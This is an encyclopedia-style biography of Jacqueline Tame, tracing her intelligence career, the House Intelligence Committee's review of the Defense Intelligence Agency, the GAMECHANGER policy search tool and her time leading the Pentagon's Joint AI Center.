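# Jacqueline Tame: A Career from House Intelligence Committee Staff to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and Defense Technology

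## Intelligence agencies and the House Intelligence Committee, to 2018

Jacqueline Tame is a former US intelligence and defense official who later moved to technology companies, a venture capital firm and a defense-technology nonprofit. In government she started GAMECHANGER, a search tool for the rules that govern the Department of Defense (DoD, called the Department of War in its own 2026 documents), and served as acting deputy director of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Her career is of interest mainly because she worked in both Congress and the Pentagon on how a very large department keeps track of who is responsible for what.

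Most public details of Tame's career come from short biographies on the websites of employers and event organizers. The fullest is Common Mission Project's *Jacqueline Tame*. It shares long passages word for word with Potomac Officers Club's *Jacqueline Tame*, which dates from her time at the JAIC, and with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's speaker page, *Jacqueline Tame*. The three therefore count as a single account, presumably Tame's own.

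### The institutions

The House Intelligence Committee (formally the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence) oversees the US intelligence agencies and authorizes their budgets. Congress set it up in 1977, a year after the Senate's equivalent, after investigations exposed abuses by the agencies, according to CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank. Its main tool is the intelligence authorization bill, which can also move or abolish offices. The armed services and appropriations committees also have a say over agencies inside DoD.

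Much of Tame's early work concerned one such agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which collects and analyzes intelligence on foreign militaries for policymakers and the armed forces (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2017 it had 16,500 employees and a presence in 140 countries, according to Roll Call's *House Eyes Overhaul of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2017). DIA dates from 1961, and a 1986 law made it a combat support agency, with a formal duty to serve forces in the field. It also belongs to the wider intelligence community, which the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates. Over the decades, both the Pentagon and the DNI have given it work.

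Within DoD, the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence supervises DIA on the Secretary's behalf, along with the National Security Agency, the agencies for spy satellites and for maps and imagery, and the Defense Security Service. The under secretary also writes DoD's intelligence policy and makes sure that the agencies respond to what operational forces need (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Congress later added "and Security" to the title, and Tame's biographies use the longer version for a post she took up before the change.

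Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan created the JAIC in a memorandum of 27 June 2018. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to DoD's leaders, had urged the department in October 2016 to create a central, well-funded organization for AI, as GovAI's *JAIC* recounts. Shanahan told the center to speed up the delivery of AI tools, widen their effect across the department and synchronize DoD's AI activities, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Covington (2018). The center reported to the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, who oversaw the department's computing and communications. Its first director was Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general and no relation of the deputy secretary. He had run Project Maven, a DoD program that used image recognition to identify targets.

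Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the JAIC would oversee almost all AI work in the armed services and defense agencies, except projects under $15 million. Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, described somewhat weaker authority to a House subcommittee that December. He said the center would coordinate projects above $15 million but would not control their execution or funding. Its influence would come from common tools, data practices and testing standards. It would also lead some projects itself, with staff on rotation from across DoD, and help individual services with theirs. The first projects included software to forecast maintenance on H-60 helicopters and AI support for the response to hurricanes and wildfires. Deasy linked the center to the National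 Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. In section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act, Congress called for a joint approach to DoD's AI efforts.

### CIA, the DNI's office and DIA

Tame began at the Central Intelligence Agency, leading a team of futures analysts. Such analysts try to work out what an agency will face years ahead so that it can decide what to invest in now. *Jacqueline Tame*, a biography from Playground, the venture capital firm she later joined, links this work to planning and buying technical collection systems, which include satellites and other sensors.

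She then moved to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, where she continued to do closely related work. She helped draw up the intelligence community's priorities and publish the guidance that agencies use to plan their programs and budgets. She also led policy reviews across the community and DoD that fed into the formal processes for deciding what capabilities the agencies require and for acquiring major systems.

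Tame's first job at DIA was counterterrorism mission manager, a post that generally involves coordinating an agency's work on one subject across its separate offices. *GAMECHANGER*, a Brookings case study that draws on interviews with her, describes her anger at seeing counterterrorism planning suffer because people did not know which policies applied or how to comply with them. Operators in the field sent their questions to distant lawyers who lacked the context and some of the facts, so answers came slowly and often left too much unresolved. Brookings does not say which job she was recalling, though the DIA post is the only one in her biographies with counterterrorism in its title.

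Tame's second DIA job was senior policy advisor to the agency's chief performance officer and deputy director. In 2015 she was at the Naval War College, where she earned a master's degree in national security and strategic studies. While there, she was the only civilian selected for a one-year fellowship on the Strategic Studies Group of the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's top officer. She then returned to DIA as chief of customer engagement. The agency calls the people who use its intelligence "customers", and Tame worked on its support to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

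Of these posts, only the fellowship has a year attached. According to the biographies, she served in the executive branch for a decade before moving to Congress. If she moved in 2016 or 2017, which fits the fellowship and the committee work that followed, she started at the CIA in about 2006 or 2007.

### The DIA monitor and the committee's review

Tame was the "DIA monitor" on the House Intelligence Committee's staff. A monitor follows one agency or set of programs for the committee, reviewing its budget request, taking its briefings, and preparing the questions and draft provisions that members take up. Potomac Officers Club's *Angel Smith* also uses "program monitor" for a former Marine pilot who joined the same staff in 2016. Playground describes Tame more broadly as a senior professional staff member who oversaw the defense intelligence portfolio.

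DIA was then an obvious target for reform. David Shedd, a former acting director of the agency, told C4ISRNET (*House intel committee looks to streamline DIA*, 2017) that DIA had been getting whatever did not fit neatly elsewhere in defense intelligence. The committee counted more than 100 functions at DIA, up from 19, while the agency's website listed 87 missions. The gap may reflect how loosely people used words like "function" and "mission", which the committee later tried to define in law.

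The committee began its review in spring 2017, after earlier reviews by the Joint Chiefs, the DNI's office and the Under Secretary. Congress had also already ordered another study from the Under Secretary, due in early 2018. An unnamed congressional official told Roll Call that the committee hoped to reorganize DIA roughly as the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had reorganized the Pentagon. DIA's spokesman responded that the agency had the most diverse missions and the largest customer base in the intelligence community. The House Armed Services Committee reserved judgment until the review was complete.

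The first results came within months, in the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2018 (H.R. 3180). The House Intelligence Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis and Explanation* attributes section 412 of that bill to the review's "initial findings". The section would have:

- moved the Information Review Task Force, which DIA had formed to assess the damage from Chelsea Manning's leaks to WikiLeaks, to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff;
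- moved the Watchlisting Branch to the Joint Staff's director for intelligence;
- abolished the Identity Intelligence Project Office and the Counter-Threat Finance Program, the second of which tracked the money of terrorist groups;
- moved the National Intelligence University to the DNI on 1 October 2020.

A congressional aide told Roll Call that the Treasury was better placed to follow terrorist money. The House passed the bill on 28 July 2017, but the Senate had its own version, so that vote alone changed nothing at DIA.

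By the following summer the committee had turned from particular offices to how DIA acquired its tasks. The House Intelligence Committee's *Matthew Young Pollard Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 2018 and 2019* (2018), its report on H.R. 6237, contains section 2432, "Framework for roles, missions, and functions of Defense Intelligence Agency". The section would require the DNI and the Secretary of Defense to jointly set up a repeatable procedure for adding, transferring or ending any DIA task. Whoever proposed a change would have to justify it and identify any other part of the government already doing the work. For a new task, officials would also have to assess which agency suited it best, what it would cost and where the money would come from. The heads of the affected agencies would assess the risks together. The section also called for agreed definitions of ten terms, including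 "function", "mission", "role" and "responsibility". Section 2433 would have required the Secretary to consult the DNI when carrying out certain intelligence duties.

A provision much like section 2432 became law first, as section 1626 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA (Public Law 115-232, 13 August 2018). CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US statutes, gives the full text. Both provisions are meant to prevent misaligned resources and the "unauthorized expansion of mission parameters", and their wording is too similar for coincidence. The NDAA version is wider, covering every combat support agency that belongs to the intelligence community, along with DoD's other intelligence components. It also puts the Secretary of Defense in charge, "in coordination with" the DNI, whereas the committee had wanted the two to act jointly. It replaces the required joint risk assessment with a reevaluation of which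 DoD intelligence units should formally count as part of the intelligence community. Congress wanted a briefing within 180 days and a report on the new policy within 270 days, which meant February and May 2019.

The intelligence bills moved more slowly. The explanatory statement for the intelligence legislation of December 2019, printed in the Congressional Record (2019), still included direction that originated in fiscal 2018 and 2019.

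The review itself ended in late 2018, and most of it is still secret. The committee had wanted to publish the whole report, but after a classification review it could release only the executive summary, in June 2019. In its announcement, the House Intelligence Committee (2019) praised DIA's intelligence on foreign military capabilities. It found long-standing weaknesses in support to planning and targeting, in analysis, and in the management of defense intelligence collection, and blamed them partly on a difficult command structure and partly on the pile-up of responsibilities. There were four recommendations:

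1. The DNI and the Secretary of Defense should decide which DIA roles to transfer, merge or end, and create a framework for assigning new ones.
2. The Secretary should separate the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, known as the J2, from DIA administratively.
3. DIA's responsibilities for managing intelligence matters across DoD should go to the head of that directorate.
4. DIA should bring in outside experts through an "Entrepreneur-in-Residence" program.

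The first of these is essentially what section 1626 had already required. By June 2019, according to the committee, the agencies had also begun moving the National Intelligence University and some other programs from DIA to the DNI's office, a change that originated in section 412. These results are real, but much smaller than a second Goldwater-Nichols.

The committee's announcement does not name Tame, and in it the chairman, Adam Schiff, credited the work to the committee's staff. Only the Common Mission Project and Potomac Officers Club biographies say that she "led a 14-month long review", drew up a roadmap for defense intelligence reform and put the findings into a committee report and the fiscal 2019 NDAA. The Chamber of Commerce page mentions the monitor job but not the review. The claim is still plausible, because the staff member assigned to DIA would be the natural person to run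 a review of DIA, and the NDAA contains a matching provision. Fourteen months from spring 2017 also ends in about the summer of 2018, when the committee reported H.R. 6237, with the remaining months perhaps going to the final report. The public record does not show how much of the analysis or the legislative drafting was Tame's own.

### Return to the Pentagon

In late 2018 Tame returned to DoD as Senior Advisor for Strategic Assessment and Integration to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. According to her biographies, her job was to lead the implementation of several reforms she had recommended while working in Congress. This fits the circumstances, since the first deadline under section 1626 was only months away and the Under Secretary's office supervised most of the agencies concerned.

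According to the biographies, she designed a "comprehensive framework" for assessing the health and readiness of DoD's intelligence and security components. She also advised the Under Secretary on running defense intelligence as a single enterprise and measuring its performance. The biographies' description of her framework does not quite match the one Congress had ordered in Section 1626, which is about how to decide which agency gets which task, not how to judge the agencies' condition. The two may have been parts of one effort.

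The framework left the office's wider problems unresolved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found unclear roles and responsibilities in the Under Secretary's oversight of defense intelligence and security. One of the governance bodies involved had not met for several years. Tame's other project in the post, GAMECHANGER, has a much fuller public record.

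## GAMECHANGER, the policy search tool, 2018 to 2026

GAMECHANGER ran from May 2020 to June 2026 and searched laws and executive orders as well as DoD's own directives. Most of what is public about its origins comes from the Brookings case study, which apparently dates from late 2025. Brookings interviewed Tame, other members of the development team and regular users. Booz Allen, the contractor that built the tool, let its employees take part. So did the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the JAIC's programs in 2022. Most of the interviewees therefore had some stake in the project. A Google grant fund supported the study, and Google now supplies the AI service that is replacing GAMECHANGER.

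### The problem and the pitch

The counterterrorism planning that had angered Tame was one example of a wider problem. Over several years she had watched DoD offices delay their work, including replies to Congress, because they could not find their own authorities or tell how one rule affected another. She told Brookings that if people knew what was in the policies and how they interacted, "we could fix a lot of things".

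Stuart Wagner, another of the project's founders, described how the new head of a DoD agency asked what the agency's authorities and responsibilities were, and the staff spent nearly a year finding and reading documents to answer. The House Intelligence Committee had asked much the same question about DIA. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, repeated Wagner's example in a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, *Maligned Pentagon AI program ‘GAMECHANGER’ might inspire Congress*. Wagner also said that forces have to check planned operations against the laws of war every day, and that an operation can't go ahead if understanding the policies takes longer than the time available.

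In late 2018 Tame took the idea to Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, whom she knew slightly from his time at Project Maven. She told him that a policy tool would "save the Department billions of dollars, and lives, and is congressionally mandated". She may have been referring to section 1626 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, though it did not call for any software. Shanahan and his deputy had run into the same problem, and he made the prototype a flagship JAIC project.

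Tame still worked for the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, so at first she was the JAIC's client. According to the Common Mission Project biography, she designed GAMECHANGER, secured its funding and oversaw its development from that office. DIA's press release *GAMECHANGER* (2022) does not mention Tame and instead credits Jonathan Terrell, a DIA officer on rotation to the same office in 2019, and his teammates there. The accounts are compatible if Terrell helped build support for the project across DoD, as DIA described. Brookings leaves little doubt that the idea and the original pitch were Tame's, but other people did much of the engineering.

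### A small team and a contractor

For about eight months the JAIC staffed the project with people on temporary assignment from other offices. It then hired an experienced technical project manager from another national security agency. Around the same time Shanahan met Michael Conlin, DoD's chief data officer, who had joined from the private sector in July 2018. Two data specialists on Conlin's staff had independently noticed the same problem with DoD's policies. Shanahan put them in touch with Tame, and they became what she called "a little team".

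The team wrote code that found connections across a set of policy documents, but one member called the results only "toy things". DoD's security rules made it very hard to go further. Team members could not move code from one person's computer to a shared network, or get the free, open-source tools that programmers ordinarily use to share, track and test their work. The rules were unlikely to change in time, so the team pressed the JAIC to bring in a company.

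Tame wanted Booz Allen because it was already DoD's contractor for Advana, a data platform that DoD launched in 2018. Advana gathers data from the department's separate record systems so that analysts can combine them. It began as a tool for the comptroller, DoD's chief financial officer, and expanded during the COVID-19 pandemic to cover subjects such as logistics, personnel and medical operations. Tame hoped eventually to connect policies to this data so that users could estimate, for example, what a policy change would cost.

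The JAIC could not yet award contracts itself, so it negotiated to add GAMECHANGER to the existing Advana contract, on condition that the small team kept its leadership roles. Booz Allen took over development in early 2020, using its own computers, and would connect the finished application to DoD's network. Large parts of the material were public, though some people doubted that this approach could work without access to the official documents on government networks.

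The government staff also insisted on writing code themselves inside Booz Allen's systems, which raised questions of risk and liability for the company. Both sides eventually changed their usual practices on hiring, code ownership and open-source software.

The team insisted on open-source code. It wanted to build with existing free components because, as one member put it, they did not need a machine learning expert with a doctorate, only "the best of the free stuff". It also wanted DoD to publish the finished code, which Booz Allen had not done in its earlier work for the department. The team had considered commercial language software but found nothing suitable. Tame explained that DoD policies "are not written in English", meaning that they have their own conventions, which ordinary software handled badly.

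A combined team of 25 to 30 people started work in March 2020, and GAMECHANGER went live on Advana in May. That is very quick for DoD, where security approval alone takes a lot of paperwork. The earlier prototype and the existing platform must have helped. Brookings puts the program's funding from 2019 to 2024 at "somewhere between $8 million and $15 million".

### How the search tool worked, and what Tame had wanted

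GAMECHANGER used natural language processing (NLP), meaning software techniques for handling ordinary written language. The basic design was that of any search engine, with one addition:

1. A program called a crawler scanned the policy documents and recorded what they contained.
2. A second program turned this into an index, a structured catalog of the language in each document.
3. When a user entered a search term, the tool used the index to rank the documents by relevance.
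4. A graph then showed which other documents a policy cited. Each document was a point in the graph, and each reference a line between two points.

The developers took existing language models trained on large general collections of text and trained them further on DoD's own language, according to Booz Allen's *Super Intelligence Simplifies DOD Decision Making*. They also collected data on users' behavior to improve the ranking.

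Advana has no power to make any part of DoD hand over data, so the team had to persuade the offices that owned each collection to share their documents. The team eventually secured 53 official sources, but the library never included every policy that applied to the department.

Tame had wanted a much more ambitious tool. A user would describe a mission and the current conditions, and the software would classify a given action as permitted, not permitted, or in need of a lawyer's review. To do this, it would have to determine what each rule required, whether it applied to the case, and which rule prevailed when two conflicted. A citation graph falls far short of this because it shows only that one directive refers to another, not whether the first overrides the second.

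By comparing policies in this way, the decision aid would also have exposed those that were out of date, superseded or contradictory, and DoD could then have cleaned them up.

The aim changed after Tame took a larger role at the JAIC in 2019 and had less time for the project. The combined team at first continued work on the decision aid, then decided to build "a DOD policy Google" instead. Brookings attributes the change largely to Tame's promotion, which left the program without its main champion. That is plausible, but the difficulty of the original idea probably mattered too. The language software available in 2020 was far better at finding documents than at reasoning about them, and a wrong answer about what the law allows is much more dangerous than a poor search result.

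The new aim brought a different set of users. Tame had been thinking of anyone who had to apply a policy quickly, including operators in the field. The team designed the search tool around five types of user, all civilians who wrote, researched, reviewed or managed policy. These specialists could now find documents faster, but they still had to do the comparing and summarizing themselves. A plain search tool still had a wide potential audience, because almost everyone in DoD occasionally has to look up a rule.

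Booz Allen lists summarization and question-answering among the techniques the finished GAMECHANGER could apply, but Brookings found that it did not summarize documents or analyze what was permissible. The likely explanation is that the underlying system could run models for these tasks but the application did not offer these functions to ordinary users.

JAIC's *Meet the Gamechanging App That Uses AI to Simplify DoD Policy Making* (2021) also described a planned comparison tool. A user would upload a draft policy, and the software would find documents, paragraphs and sentences with a similar meaning. This was a step toward Tame's idea, but similar passages may agree with each other, so someone would still have to read them to check for conflicts.

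### Use and time saved

Before the launch, Tame had built interest among people who did this kind of work, and about 20 of them tried the earliest version and told others about it. The team later held demonstrations and regular office hours, and experimented with a newsletter. It considered approaching the offices most likely to need the tool but did not, and even policy specialists told Brookings they had heard of it by word of mouth.

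According to Brookings, the number of users grew from roughly 20 in 2022 to 21,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure cannot be a total, because the JAIC had already counted 7,000 users and 101,000 queries by October 2021. It may refer to the original testers or to a restarted count. The JAIC reported 7,500 users in February 2022, which is a fairer starting point and makes the growth nearly threefold. That is a good result for a specialized tool, although 21,000 people are less than 1% of DoD's roughly three million military and civilian personnel. Early use was not especially heavy either, averaging about 14 queries per user in the first 17 months.

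Claims about how much time the tool saved vary widely. The Common Mission Project biography says it cut policy and legal queries and analysis from "months to seconds". CDAO (2026) says it often reduced research from months to hours. The users Brookings interviewed said it reduced hours to minutes.

The search itself may well take seconds. DIA similarly said that policymakers could get from a statute to the relevant DoD regulations "within seconds". But searching is only part of a job that takes months. In Wagner's example, the staff also had to read the documents, which GAMECHANGER could not do for them. The claim of a reduction from hours to minutes is the most believable of the three, since it comes from people who did the work and concerns a narrower task.

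One of these users, who ran a policy office, described an officer responsible for 42 personnel policies, each about 22 to 25 pages long. Every policy cites laws, regulations and other directives held in several systems. The user said that confirming the references might take three hours by hand and "probably" 10 minutes with GAMECHANGER. This was an illustration, not a timed comparison, but it shows that a search tool would help most with checking references.

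A member of the development team gave Brookings a much larger estimate for the whole department. A policy generally takes seven hours to review and often goes to more than 50 organizations, for a total of about 1,400 hours. At 12 policies a month, that makes 16,800 hours, or 700 days, of "opportunity to save".

The first step does not follow from the numbers given. Seven hours in each of 50 organizations is 350 hours, so a total of 1,400 requires about four reviewers per organization, which is quite possible but not included in the estimate. With one reviewer each, the monthly total falls to 4,200 hours. The estimate also converts 16,800 hours to 700 days by counting 24 hours per day. With eight-hour working days, the total would be 2,100 days.

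More importantly, these figures estimate the total time spent on reviews, not the time GAMECHANGER saved. If searching took two of the seven hours and the tool eliminated that time entirely, it would save 4,800 hours a month based on the team's total, or 1,200 with one reviewer per organization, provided every reviewer used it. Even the lower figure would be worthwhile for a program of this cost, but no published measurement shows how much time the tool actually saved.

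Users told Brookings that, besides being fast, the tool found relevant documents that a manual search would have missed, and that this made them more confident in their work. In Booz Allen's data, the number of documents returned per search fell noticeably, while users kept opening about the same number. Brookings takes this as a sign that the results became more accurate. That is probably right, though the same pattern could appear if the tool had begun to miss relevant documents.

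### An argument about bureaucracy

The tool received little press attention until September 2023, when The Intercept's *Pentagon’s Budget Is So Bloated That It Needs an AI Program* presented it as evidence of how unmanageable DoD had become. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military spending, called the need for such a tool "an indictment of how they operate". In his view, DoD and Congress kept adding policies, weapons and spending without cutting old ones, and better searching would not change that. Julia Gledhill of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it should be a "wake-up call" for lawmakers who gave DoD more money than it requested. The article also quoted the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had called the department's guidance "byzantine and labyrinthine".

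The Intercept mistakenly described the JAIC as part of the Air Force and dated the tool's creation to 2022, two years after its launch. These errors do not affect Hartung's main point.

Pahlka's piece in The Hill replied to this article. She argued that mocking the project would demoralize the public servants trying to improve matters and would strengthen their opponents inside DoD. Many of the rules also come from Congress, the White House and the courts, so DoD cannot simply discard them. Pahlka was not entirely detached, as she had served on the Defense Innovation Board, which had called for a central AI organization.

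The two sides agreed on more than the tone suggests. Pahlka accepted that a sweeping simplification of the rules would be far better than a tool for searching them, and she proposed that Congress use AI to draft shorter versions and repeal the rest. Hartung's criticism was fair for the search tool DoD built, but it applies less well to Tame's original plan, because the decision aid would also have found redundant and contradictory policies.

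### New owners and the move to GenAI.mil

The JAIC transferred GAMECHANGER to the comptroller on 1 February 2022. By then its library held 38,000 documents from 28 sources. According to the JAIC, Gregory Little, the deputy comptroller, was most interested in using the tool on budget documents. The CDAO took responsibility for the program that summer.

By this time the original government team had left the project, and its members eventually left DoD too. Some were burned out and others wanted a new challenge, but all complained to Brookings about the obstacles to developing software in the department. One said the work "wasn't professionally productive" because nobody was assessing them on it.

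GAMECHANGER's code was open-source and fairly general, so developers could adapt it to other collections of documents, and they made versions for DoD's contracts and budgets. The FBI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyzes imagery, now also have their own versions. Each version needed separate training and tuning, but the core search functions came directly from GAMECHANGER.

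Generative AI then surpassed GAMECHANGER, which could find documents but had no chat function for discussing them. Its team did not plan to add one. In December 2025 DoD launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini. On 23 June 2026 CDAO announced that policy search would move to GenAI.mil from the War Data Platform, apparently Advana's successor. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said the move would simplify access and bring in new users.

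Three days later CDAO retired the old application. GAMECHANGER's data, by now more than 50,000 documents, were to go into Gemini Enterprise. Users would get only a beta version at first, and the full service later in the summer. The potential audience is much larger, though its members may not all search for policies. Graham (2026) reported that September that GenAI.mil had more than two million users in one week.

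The new service is much closer in form to what Tame first wanted. According to CDAO, users can ask a question in ordinary language, and Gemini can retrieve relevant documents and base its answer on them. Google Cloud (2025) lists summarizing policy handbooks and drawing up compliance checklists for particular projects as example uses. Staff have also been able to build their own AI agents on the platform since March 2026, as Kelly (2026) announced in *Gemini for Government*. An office could presumably build one that checked the details of a planned action against the policy library.

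But that is still some way from a dependable decision aid. CDAO has promised policy search but not rulings on what is permitted, and it has not announced any function that reconciles conflicting policies or decides when to refer a case to a lawyer. The service is also for unclassified work, while many of the field operations Tame had in mind would involve classified details.

Before the move, Brookings judged that none of the existing tools would meet Tame's original need. It warned that general AI tools might lack relevant documents or misread DoD's peculiar language. Transferring GAMECHANGER's library should help with the missing documents. Checking whether a tool misreads DoD's language requires a test on real policy questions with known answers, and DoD has not published one.

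## Performance chief and acting deputy director at the Joint AI Center, to 2021

Tame was the JAIC's first chief performance officer and its acting deputy director. She had approached the center in late 2018 as an outsider with an idea for a policy tool. During her time there, the center shifted from building AI itself to helping other DoD offices build it.

### Dates and titles

Brookings says Tame moved to a more senior position at the JAIC in 2019 but does not name the position. That date fits poorly with its account of GAMECHANGER, in which the promotion led the developers to give up the decision aid. The team with Booz Allen was still working on that aid when the team started in March 2020, so a promotion in 2020 would fit better. Tame may also have joined the staff in 2019 and become acting deputy director the following year. The JAIC does not seem to have publicly announced either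 appointment.

Tame was both performance chief and acting deputy director by 3 December 2020, when The Convergence, the US Army's Mad Scientist podcast, released an episode with her titled *Bringing AI to the Joint Force*. A month later the JAIC website listed her as "Deputy Director". That was probably shorthand, since press reports from February and March 2021 still described her as acting deputy director.

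Tame was still in office on 9 March 2021, when Federal News Network published an interview with her. Mark Gorak, a retired Army colonel, replaced her in April, according to Leadership Connect's *Mark Gorak joins JAIC as deputy director*. The notice gives no year, but only 2021 fits the other dates. On 27 May the AI company Clarifai (2021) announced her as an adviser and described her as the JAIC's former acting deputy director. She therefore probably left in March or April. Gorak's arrival would have ended her acting appointment, but no source explains why she left DoD altogether.

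### The performance framework

A chief performance officer sets out what an organization should achieve and checks whether it does. Tame knew the role from DIA, where she had advised the agency's own chief performance officer. At the JAIC, according to Common Mission Project, she designed DoD's "inaugural AI performance framework", which joined two kinds of information:

- the roles, responsibilities and functions that laws and policies gave the organization;
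- "customer-defined indicators of success", meaning results that the offices using its services had chosen as the test of whether those services worked.

The aim was "repeatable, outcome-based performance data". Repeatable data come from measuring the same thing the same way each time, so that figures can be compared from year to year. Outcome-based data describe what changed for the customer, rather than how many projects the center started or how much it spent.

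No version of the framework appears to be public, so its actual measures are unknown. Suppose, as an illustration, that a policy makes the JAIC responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI, and the center gives a supply depot software that predicts which spare parts it will need. The center could count the delivery as a success, but the depot might care only about how many aircraft are grounded waiting for a part. Under a framework like Tame's, the center would record that number before the software arrived and every six months afterwards, and report it against its duty to speed up adoption.

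Letting customers define success makes it harder for an office to grade itself on its activity. But a customer can choose an easy target. In the example, a larger parts budget might also get the aircraft flying again without the software. Some of the JAIC's duties, such as coordinating AI work across DoD, have no obvious customer.

Tame's work on the DIA review and GAMECHANGER had been about finding out who was responsible for what. The framework added a way to judge whether an office carried out its responsibilities well.

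It is unclear how far the work got. The Potomac Officers Club biography, written while Tame was acting deputy director, describes her as still "developing a comprehensive methodology for strategic assessments", which may be the same project. Nothing public shows the center using the finished framework. The center's September 2021 organization chart, which JAIC (2021) published a few months after Tame left, has no chief performance officer but does have a chief operations officer, who may have inherited some of the work.

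### Daily management and outside relations

As acting deputy director, Tame oversaw the daily operations of a center with more than 200 people and $250 million, presumably its annual budget. She was also its chief representative to the White House, Congress and the National Security Commission on AI. Her biographies describe this work as raising awareness of the center's programs, securing support for its policy priorities and ensuring "sustained financial investment". She also advised the center's leaders on the federal budget and legislation.

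Congress had created the Commission in the fiscal 2019 NDAA as an independent body to consider how the United States should advance AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman, according to NDIA's *National Security AI Conference & Exhibition* (2021). Schmidt had also become chairman of the Defense Innovation Board in 2016, the year the board urged DoD to set up a central AI organization.

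The Commission could only recommend changes to Congress and the administration. About half of its final recommendations, which came out in March 2021, concerned defense. Michael Groen, the Marine Corps lieutenant general who had become the JAIC's director on 1 October 2020, told Breaking Defense that the center was "already working on two-thirds of them". This suggests that the two bodies largely agreed, though "working on" a recommendation could mean doing very little. No public source shows what Tame asked the Commission for or whether she influenced its advice.

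### New authority from Congress

The JAIC had two long-standing institutional problems. It reported to the chief information officer, which gave it a lower standing than an office reporting directly to DoD's top leaders. It also had no power to award contracts, as the GAMECHANGER team had found. Contracting through other DoD offices took time and made it harder to deal with companies. In May 2020 Jack Shanahan, then director, said the JAIC would need its own buying authority within two years.

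Congress dealt with both problems in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which became law on 1 January 2021. Section 232 required the center's director to report to the deputy secretary of defense. Section 808 gave the director authority to buy goods and services, with a limit of $75 million a year on new contracts through fiscal 2025. These changes made the center more independent, but the limit was low by DoD's standards, and the center still needed contracting staff and procedures before it could use the authority. By September 2021 its organization chart included a directorate for plans, budget and acquisitions.

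The law had already settled the reporting line by 2021, although the new arrangement lasted only until the CDAO took over in 2022. Brookings instead treats the reporting line as still under discussion until 2021, when DoD's plan to reorganize its technology offices made the question moot.

Given her duties, Tame probably discussed these provisions with Congress if she was in the post while members were drafting them, but no source credits her with either one. Clarifai called her one of the few people to have "successfully worked with Congress to define and fund" the government's AI policy, but the company was announcing her as its adviser and did not name any law.

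### From building AI to helping others build it

Under its original model, the JAIC itself ran some projects, called "National Mission Initiatives". It also helped individual services and agencies with their own "Component Mission Initiatives" by providing funding, data management and long-term support.

In November 2020 Groen announced a reorganization that put much more emphasis on that kind of help, according to Breaking Defense's *JAIC To Evangelize AI Across DoD* (2020). The center would form "fly-away teams" to visit military commands and defense agencies that had a problem AI might solve but did not know where to start. Each team would include technical experts, policy specialists and military personnel. The team would look at what data the organization had and explain what it needed to do before it could use AI. The center would then help the organization find a suitable contractor.

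The other main element was the Joint Common Foundation, a set of cloud-based tools that any part of DoD could use to organize its data and develop its own AI. An early version was due in 2021. Similar tools might have spared the GAMECHANGER team some of its early trouble with DoD's networks.

The center called the new approach "JAIC 2.0". Tame explained the reasons for it at an intelligence technology conference in February 2021, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Culture, Not Tech, Is Obstacle To JADC2* (2021). She said that the services and combatant commands were increasingly taking on their own AI projects, and that Army Futures Command, Special Operations Command and the Air Force had "matured quite a bit", but that DoD lacked the "connective tissue" between their systems. After two and a half years of assessing the department's readiness for AI, she said, the center had concluded that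 the "critical building blocks" for using it across the force were "not there yet". This is the nearest thing to a public finding from the JAIC's assessment work under Tame, although she was speaking for the whole center and gave no data.

The center's size also made the change sensible. The $250 million in Tame's biography is less than 0.04% of the $715 billion defense budget that the Biden administration proposed in April 2021, according to Defense News' *JAIC director with flat budgets turn to AI to save money* (2021). An office that small could build a few useful tools, but not most of the AI DoD might want. But its success now depended on other offices, which would own the finished tools and could ignore its advice. Counting the center's own projects also became a less useful way to measure success, so a framework based on customers' results became more relevant.

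The change was gradual. The JAIC's website still described the old project model in January 2021, and Tame said in February that the center continued to build some AI itself. Groen announced the reorganization, and Tame's public role was to explain it. It is unclear from the sources who designed it.

### Data, culture and logistics

Tame's main argument at the February conference was that DoD's obstacles to using AI were mostly organizational. She said the answer was "really going to be about the education first", rather than the technology people expected. For example, DoD's strategies called data a shared asset, but the department had several thousand security classification guides, which in her view let people claim that they "own data". A similar problem had led to GAMECHANGER. Classification guides also protect real secrets, and the article does not report how Tame would have separated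 necessary restrictions from those people used to claim ownership.

She applied the same argument to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to let all the services and US allies share targeting data, intelligence and orders. Many people in DoD saw it as a communications or IT project, and Tame said the center had to keep repeating that it was "a warfighting issue". She also warned that AI was "not a panacea" and that no one could "just sprinkle AI on all these legacy systems" and expect them to work together.

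These were the center's standard positions as well as Tame's own. Groen had also said that commanders could not leave JADC2 to their IT departments. That March, a headline in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JAIC Chief* (2021) summarized his view as "Culture and Process Biggest Barriers".

In the March interview with Federal News Network, Tame said the center was choosing 2021 projects that could spread quickly to many parts of DoD, which led it to back-office functions, especially logistics. The center was working with US Transportation Command, which moves forces and equipment around the world, and the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages supplies. Tame said the technology was "actually pretty mature" in areas with plenty of data, and she expected some of the largest returns there. Private companies have similar problems with inventory and supply chains, so DoD could learn from their experience.

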